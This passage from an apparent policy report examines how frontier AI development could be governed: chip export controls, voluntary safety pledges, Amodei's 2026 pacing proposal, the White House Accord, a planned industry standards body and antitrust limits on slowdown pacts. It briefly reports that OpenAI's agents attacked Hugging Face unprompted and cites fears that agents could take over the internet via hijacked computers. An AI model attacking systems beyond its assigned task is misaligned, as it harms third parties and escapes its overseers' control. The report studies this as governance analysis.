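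Open-weight models are harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. A government can stop companies from selling services based on such a model, but it can't easily stop people from copying it. Being shut out of a market also costs the developer little if it wasn't charging for the model. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports only of unpublished model weights, and the November rule removed that control.

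Chip controls can restrict the training of open-weight models, because training takes a lot of computing power. Running a trained model takes much less, so an outsider with few chips can still use one that someone else has trained. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also expects better algorithms to reduce the number of chips that dangerous training requires, though it thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage this way.

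A state that can't buy chips may learn to make them. O'Keefe noted in 2024 that China was trying to build an independent chip industry, and the MIRI team describes China's progress as slow because the technology is complex. The United States has also tried to limit the use of Chinese chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports official guidance that using advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend risks violating American export rules. The guidance can deter companies that need American technology, but not those that have already lost access to it.

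How the United States uses its control over chips today affects how long that control will last. A country that can't buy chips whatever it does has every reason to build its own industry, and once it succeeds, threatening to withhold chips no longer works. It has less reason to pay for that industry if it can keep buying chips by meeting a standard. Using chip controls to compete with rivals may therefore make them less useful for enforcing a later safety agreement.

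### Retaliation and the cost of exclusion

European enforcement has already drawn threats. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same danger in climate clubs. The Commission might decide that restricting an American model isn't worth a trade war, and a developer that expects this has less reason to comply.

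Restrictions can hurt the country that imposes them even when nobody retaliates. A ban on chip exports hurts domestic chipmakers, whereas a ban on AI imports can help domestic developers by protecting them from careless competitors, which gives a government a selfish reason to maintain it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that excessive controls would cut American technology companies off from major foreign markets and probably slow AI development. It preferred different rules for different groups of countries, with chips as a bargaining tool. Export bans are therefore likely to face more domestic opposition than import bans, even though the targeted country would find it harder to replace chips than customers.

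### Can anyone exclude a state that leads in AI?

The United States is least threatened by losing access, because it has the leading developers and designs most of the chips. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that it needs little from other countries on AI. Most of those countries fear losing American models and computing power. But Leicht says they showed surprisingly little interest in bargaining over their places under the AI Diffusion Rule, so some governments may not yet value chips enough to change their policies for them.

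Taiwan and the Netherlands could deny American companies the factories and machines they depend on, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, and both countries would risk losing a vital ally. China is less able to do without foreign technology, but its large home market can support a domestic industry. The MIRI team accepts that the United States and China would both have to be in its coalition, and expects them to join early because they too would be in danger. Access conditions could then help them bring in other countries, but could hardly have forced the two of them to join.

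Military AI is an even harder case, because a government that builds AI for its own use doesn't need foreign customers. The EU's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that similar exemptions are common elsewhere. The certification proposal also leaves out military AI. Scholefield and colleagues would prefer to include military AI in their treaty, but doing so would require the leading powers to open some of their most secret projects to inspection.

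Excluding a company from a market is easier than excluding the leading state where it is based. Europe couldn't cut the United States off from AI, but it can bar OpenAI and Google from selling to European customers. Whether this threat makes American developers more careful will depend partly on the US government, which can treat a penalty against one of them as an attack on the country.

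## What have AI developers agreed to so far, and what happens if they break it?

In agreements they have signed since 2023, the leading AI developers have promised to test their models, guard them against theft and let outsiders examine them. These promises mostly prescribe conduct, and the main consequence of ignoring one has been embarrassment. None of the agreements carries a penalty as severe as the European Union's power to bar a careless developer from its market.

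### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders search their models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, to label AI-generated sound and images, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Several applied only to models more powerful than any available when the commitments were made.

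In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

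The graders could give credit only for what they could read, so a company that scored zero for protecting its weights may have had excellent security and preferred not to describe it. The scores therefore mix broken promises with promises that companies kept without saying so. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything either, which is the objection Downs and colleagues raised about treaties. OpenAI, for example, had already asked outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before it made the pledge.

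The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, naming the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. A company that kept this promise could fall behind the leading developers. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, much as chemical companies under Responsible Care decided for themselves how much waste to cut.

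Twelve of the 20 companies published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues graded them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best parts of all its rivals' frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. These grades measure written plans, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its plan.

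Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a full account of its safety testing until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the commitments gave nobody the authority to decide who was right.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also make a promise on its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also requires the company to publish regular risk reports and a list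 of safety goals.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, which is a prisoners' dilemma. It also admitted that the science of testing was often too weak to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

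Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Painter also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities.

The change may also make other companies' promises harder to believe. A promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was giving it more to lose. It could do so with its own board's approval and without the agreement of any other developer or government, whereas a state that wants easier terms under a treaty has to persuade the other members or leave.

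### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that developers slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The essay proposed three steps:

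1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
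3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The essay compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Their presence raises p, the chance of catching a cheat in the compliance condition, but adds no penalty. It also costs a company much less than pausing, which helps explain why Anthropic would do it alone.

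The second step is the one that would change the race, because a developer loses less by slowing down if its rivals do too. Amodei's position therefore fits the reasoning behind February's decision better than it may seem. Anthropic had given up on pausing alone, and now asked for a slowdown that others would join.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest.

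Without such an agreement, the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that if they slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If the lead were nine months, American developers could slow down by at most nine months in total, even if making their models safe took two years. Because of this limit, Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

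### What did the other companies endorse?

The endorsements came within hours of the essay's publication on 12 September. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan. Altman did promise OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and said the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

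None of this was a pacing agreement, in which several frontier developers commit to slowing capability development while safety work catches up. The statements specified no speed or date, and no consequence for a company that carried on as before. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know they were only trying to shape regulation in their favour.

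OpenAI has since said it is doing so. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day Altman said on television that pacing sometimes meant not training a model, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. A halted release is visible and costs a company money, so it is better evidence than a statement. But outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI has slowed overall, because they don't know which models it would otherwise have trained.

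Critics worried about who would control the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules for everyone. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that, until companies settled and published their measures, independent auditing would remain voluntary and under the companies' control. Even honest and skilled evaluators will know, when they decide what to report, that the company that invited them in can later narrow their access.

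In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay also outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Such a law could supply the penalties that the September plan lacked, and it would apply to developers that had never volunteered.

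### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement named with the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although its chief executive had lunch at the White House that day.

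The accord prescribes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
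- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

This structure is better than the one Responsible Care had before 2002 because it requires an outside audit. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. An auditor that wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient. The Illinois law is meant to reduce this problem by forbidding fees that depend on the findings. The findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers sends them to a regulator or the public. Auditors also check whether controls are working, which may require much less access than Amodei's evaluators would have.

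The accord contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that publicly claimed to have controls it lacked might face a consumer-protection case, but under ordinary deception law rather than the accord.

Voluntary rules can work when companies expect something worse if they fail, as nuclear utilities did from the NRC. The accord hints at such a consequence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a line from the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. But on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to stifle the growth of AI. Companies that believed him had little reason to fear that breaking it would bring a stricter law, at least from his administration.

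On 3 December officials met the six companies to set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

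The dates make the accord easier to check. Anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor, and a company without one will find it hard to blame unclear wording. But the dates only require each layer to exist, so a company could meet all four dates with an undemanding auditor and weak minimum standards.

### The bill that failed on the same day

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to approve the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 without a recorded vote. This shortcut works only if no senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, did object, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner intends to try again. One objection shows little about how many senators would vote for the bill.

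Talks on a separate bipartisan safety bill had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce one before the November election. House Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The accord was therefore the only new federal commitment on AI safety that day, and developers had signed it voluntarily.

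### Could a new standards authority enforce anything?

Three of the signatories want a permanent body to write the rules. Hassabis had proposed one in July, led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

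The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also define what the companies' earlier voluntary commitments mean. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that the planners were still debating whether the authority should test models itself, because some of them thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources. These functions would fill gaps in existing agreements, since the accord requires an auditor but doesn't define what makes a good one, and the Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks counted as intolerable.

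FINRA, however, is a private organization that not only writes rules for American brokerages but also inspects them and punishes violations. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one available to most of them. A brokerage that FINRA expels therefore loses its business.

This power matters more than the fines. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect them. But a brokerage that earns $10 million a year will pay a $1 million fine if refusing means closing down, and only someone leaving the industry can safely ignore a fine. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and in 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the commission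 could review the decision.

The planned AI authority would copy FINRA's structure but lack the law that makes brokerages obey it. No law would stop a developer from selling models if it refused to join, left or was expelled. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plans do not set out any enforcement powers. The founders could try to block non-members themselves, for instance if Google refused to rent them computing power, but a joint boycott could break antitrust law.

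The authority might get some help with enforcement from others. Insurers could charge its members less, as the nuclear utilities' insurer does for plants with good INPO grades. If Illinois required its compulsory audits to be done by auditors the authority had approved, the authority's standards would carry legal weight there. Governments could also buy only from members. Each of these measures would depend on somebody outside the authority, and none would shut a developer out of business as completely as expulsion from FINRA does a brokerage firm.

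Participation is a problem too. The Chinese journalist 李 relays in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planners had not decided who could be a member, and that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry feared instead that the standards would become a barrier to smaller competitors. Both could happen, since a large company can do without the authority's approval, while a small one may need it to win customers.

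The original plan had included the government. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it publicly. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach consensus within the industry first. That condition gives the most reluctant companies something close to a veto. Zuckerberg and Huang did sign the accord, which leaves each company responsible for its own safety. Their signatures may mean they didn't expect it to constrain them much.

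The agreements differ more in who checks than in what a breach would cost.

| Agreement | What it prescribes | Who checks | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Testing, security, labelling and disclosure | No official checker; researchers read what companies publish | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Published risk thresholds, and no model that exceeds them | Each company; researchers grade the frameworks | Reputation |
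| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Risk reports and safety goals, with no unilateral promise to pause | Mainly Anthropic, with some outside review | Reputation; Anthropic can change the policy |
| First step of Amodei's plan, promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Ongoing access for outside evaluators | The evaluators | Reputation; the company can withdraw access |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor each company hires, and a board committee | Reputation, and a faint prospect of legislation |
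| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Approved auditors, perhaps the authority itself | Undecided; no law keeps non-members out of business |

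## Can competing developers lawfully agree to slow down?

If competing companies agree to make less of something, their customers can sue them, and in serious cases their executives can go to prison. States that agree to build fewer missiles face no such antitrust penalties. A developer's lawyers therefore have to ask whether it may legally join a pacing agreement before asking whether it would gain by joining. An illegal agreement is also hard to enforce, because no court will help one member collect a penalty that another promised to pay.

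### What the Sherman Act forbids

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would forbid many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court has long held that only unreasonable restraints are illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight, which analysed pacing agreements after Amodei's September essay, explains that courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

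Some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", looking at why the companies made them and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

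A joint limit on capability looks like a limit on output because developers compete largely by releasing better models. Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict the quantity, quality or pace of production. If the court decided that this restriction was the agreement's only purpose, even a compelling safety reason probably wouldn't make it lawful.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court answered that companies can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress could make an exception. A pacing agreement might be treated differently because developers would be restricting the dangerous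 activity directly, whereas the engineers restricted price competition in the hope of making structures safer. No court has decided whether that difference would make the agreement lawful.

### Four versions of one agreement

Suppose three developers fear that their next models could break into other companies' computers. They could respond together in at least four ways.

| Agreement | What each developer still decides alone | Likely treatment in a US court |
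|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | What to train and when to release it | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Common testing standard | What to do about a bad result | Rule of reason, probably lawful if it isn't used to exclude rivals |
| Capability checkpoint that halts training | How fast to go until a model reaches the checkpoint | Uncertain |
| Joint cap on computing power | How to use the permitted amount | Serious risk of being illegal in itself |

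Joint research is the legally safest kind of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh its effects instead of automatically condemning it, and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. But with narrow exceptions, the Act doesn't protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, as an agreement to slow down would. Holland & Knight therefore describes the Act's protection as only partial.

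The checkpoint is the hardest to judge. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer could train it further or deploy it. The companies could appeal to the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which, according to the French technology site Clubic, allows a restriction that is secondary to a legitimate project, reasonably necessary for it and no broader than it has to be. A halt that ends as soon as the model passes looks like part of a testing programme, whereas one that lasts at least six months whatever the tests find looks intended to cause delay.

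A cap on computing power applies even to models that nobody considers dangerous, so it is harder to present as part of a testing programme. It is also one of the easier limits for inspectors to verify, since large data centres are hard to hide. One of the most enforceable versions of the agreement is therefore the hardest to defend under competition law.

The wording of a proposal also matters. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, told Clubic that the developers had made their legal position harder by calling for a slowdown. They could have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. But better wording helps only if it describes what the companies do. Bergmayer also says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated aim, so a "safety protocol" that fixed everyone's release dates would still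 raise antitrust problems.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under Section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, and seek treble damages and a court order.

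The order would forbid joint limits on the speed of development, on computing power and training, and on release dates (Arab48, *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير*, 2026). Each company could still take its own safety measures. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), but they do object to rivals agreeing "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The Supreme Court raised much the same objection in the engineers' case.

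*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and a working group that they say has met regularly since then.

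The AI subscribers will have to prove that these statements, which set no speed or date, amount to an agreement. "Dario is right" may be only an opinion. Courts can infer an agreement from public announcements if matching behaviour follows. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes a September ruling against twelve manufacturers whose customers alleged at least seven rounds of parallel price increases, totalling about 30 per cent. The judge let the case continue because the closely timed announcements and increases suggested an agreement. The AI subscribers have the announcements but have not yet shown that the four companies slowed down in parallel.

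Proving a loss may be harder still, because subscription prices haven't risen. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so they get less for the same money if improvement slows. Suppose the slowdown made a subscription worth $2 a month less than it would otherwise have been. Each subscriber would lose $24 a year, which the court would triple to $72, and ten million subscribers could claim $720 million.

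But the plaintiffs concede that an agreement made in September has not yet affected the products on sale. A federal judge recently dismissed a similar claim that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the plaintiffs in that case offered no evidence that better search options would have existed without the deals. The AI subscribers would need to show how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the agreement.

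The case is still at an early stage. In late October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to split off from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November). The court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December and has not yet decided whether the companies made an agreement.

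### Do the developers need a waiver?

The developers disagree about this. Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Business Today, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver. The three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks when he said this.

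According to Stan, the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to proceed without one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, developers will have less reason to ask publicly whether a safety agreement is legal, even though a cautious company ought to ask.

Part of the disagreement comes from people discussing different agreements. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, both say companies need no exemption to collaborate on safety. It also reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing and sharing information about threats lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for a pact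 to slow innovation, because rivals agreeing to produce less is close to the core of what the law forbids. These views are compatible. Lehane's claim is probably right for shared tests, but it doesn't settle whether the companies could agree to slow down.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, defends a broader range of agreements. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects agreements that prevent one. Suppose AI services would be worth $100 billion a year to customers for 25 years, or $2.5 trillion in total, and a six-month delay would cost them $50 billion. Ignoring interest, the delay pays for itself if it makes a disaster that ends the whole market two percentage points less likely. This reasoning is sensible, but a court would find the reduction in risk as hard to estimate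 as the risks behind Weil's punitive damages. If the court decided that the agreement was illegal in itself, it wouldn't consider the estimate.

Others suspect that safety is a pretext. David Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said their request for an exemption was an excuse to build a cartel. Other critics told Clubic that any exemption would favour established companies over new ones. Developers do have a conflict of interest, since those that slow down together can spend less on training while charging the same for subscriptions. A developer that sincerely feared a disaster would favour the same agreement as one that only wanted less competitive pressure. Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix dangerous models because customers won't buy them. This argument is more convincing for faults that customers notice than for harm to people who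 never bought the product.

The risk of a federal investigation could deter even developers that expect to win in court. Clubic notes that an investigation could last for years, require millions of pages of documents and involve the devices of several hundred employees. In terms of the participation condition, that risk lowers the value of membership before anyone has shown that the agreement is illegal.

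### The carmakers that agreed not to do better

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine of about €727 million by reporting the agreement. The companies' cars sprayed a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. More fluid could clean the exhaust better but required a larger tank or more frequent refills.

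The carmakers' engineers had met for years to develop this technology, and the Commission accepted some of their cooperation, such as standardizing the opening through which drivers refilled the tank. But they had also agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each company therefore knew that its rivals wouldn't compete by cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development, rather than on fixing prices or dividing markets.

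The same thing could happen with AI safety tests. Suppose four developers agree to test each new model for exactly 30 days. None of them then has to worry that a rival will win customers by testing for 60. The agreement prescribes a safety practice, but it prevents anyone from being more careful, as the tank sizes did. An agreement to test for at least 30 days avoids that problem, though it still delays releases, and a court might ask why. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, told Clubic that developers who jointly decided not to adopt safety measures could be accused of fixing quality.

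The case is a less exact precedent for a pacing agreement, which would restrict capability for safety. But subscribers who pay for capability could describe such an agreement in almost the same words, as one among rivals not to improve what they sell. European law specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development. It allows exceptions if the benefits are large enough and consumers get a fair share, but not if the agreement eliminates competition for a substantial part of the products. A pact among all frontier developers might fail that last condition, but leaving some out would make it less effective at stopping the race.

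### Is a list of practices legally safer?

A list of prescribed practices is safer under competition law when it leaves each developer to decide how much to produce and when. Shared tests, incident reports and outside audits do this, but a compulsory waiting period or a cap on computing power restricts output, however the agreement describes it. Whether an agreement prescribes conduct or changes incentives therefore doesn't determine how competition law treats it.

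Antitrust law is strict about penalties that competitors impose on each other. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers tried to stop other manufacturers from copying its members' work. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies, and the guild audited its members' books and fined those that broke its rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court held the scheme illegal, objecting among other things that the guild had set up its own system for trying and punishing offenders. Developers could probably agree on a modest penalty for skipping an audit if the audit itself was lawful, but a fine for exceeding a joint limit on capability would only make it easier to prove that the limit was binding.

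Agreeing to exclude a rival is riskier still. A cloud company can usually decide on its own not to rent chips to a careless developer, but if several competitors agree to refuse, they may be committing an illegal group boycott. This rules out a joint trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's, so pressure on outsiders would have to come from a government, or from insurers and customers who each decide independently.

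How much government involvement helps depends on its form. Competitors may generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to that. Official encouragement protects competitors much less. In 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Court said this gave them no immunity, because they hadn't followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. The White House Accord likewise gives its signatories no immunity, though its controls and audits would probably be lawful without it.

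Even an agreement with a government can lead to an investigation. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW after they agreed with California to cut emissions by more than the federal government planned to require. The department dropped the investigation a few months later.

The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute a particular pacing agreement, but subscribers could still sue. To prevent those suits, Congress would have to pass an exemption or a safe harbour, a legal rule that limits or removes liability for those who follow stated practices. Congress could require the developers to admit new members and publish their rules, and could set the exemption to expire after a few years. These conditions would address some of the fears about a cartel.

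Congress could also impose the speed limit itself, so the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. A court order could have the same effect. Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups have sued five developers under California law to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are defending themselves against the nonprofits in San Francisco, where customers are also suing them for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

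## Where does the distinction break down for firms?

Barrett's warning that a treaty should not just tell countries what to do was meant for states, which nobody can force to join. If Congress required outside evaluation of every frontier model, a developer could lobby against the law or challenge it in court, but it could not opt out and keep doing business in the United States.

Making market access depend on joining an agreement almost removes the participation condition. In the earlier worked example, a developer that lost nothing by staying out would refuse to join if the penalty exceeded about €4.7 billion, because it might be penalised by mistake. If staying out meant losing a national market worth €10 billion to the developer, that limit would rise to about €171 billion. Few developers could pay that much, so a developer's wealth would limit the penalty well before its option to stay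 out did.

A list of practices that would be only a promise in a treaty changes a company's incentives once courts can enforce it with penalties. It is then hard to say whether the rule prescribes conduct or changes incentives.

### One practice written five ways

Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost other people $1 billion, and an outside evaluation before release would reduce the chance to 4 per cent. The evaluation costs the developer $40 million, mostly in delayed sales, and reduces the expected harm by $60 million. It is worth doing, but a developer that never pays for accidents has no reason to do it. A legislature could supply a reason in at least five ways:

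1. **A duty with a fine.** A developer that releases a model without an evaluation owes $120 million. If officials catch half of the offenders, skipping the evaluation costs $60 million on average.
2. **Part of due care.** Courts treat a developer that skipped the evaluation as negligent and make it pay for any accident the evaluation would have prevented. The chance of such an accident is 6 per cent, so skipping again costs $60 million on average.
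3. **A condition of a liability cap.** Developers are strictly liable, but one that had the evaluation never pays more than $500 million. If victims manage to collect three times in four, an unevaluated model costs its developer $75 million on average and an evaluated one $15 million.
4. **A condition of sale.** Nobody may sell an unevaluated model in a market where this one would earn $60 million.
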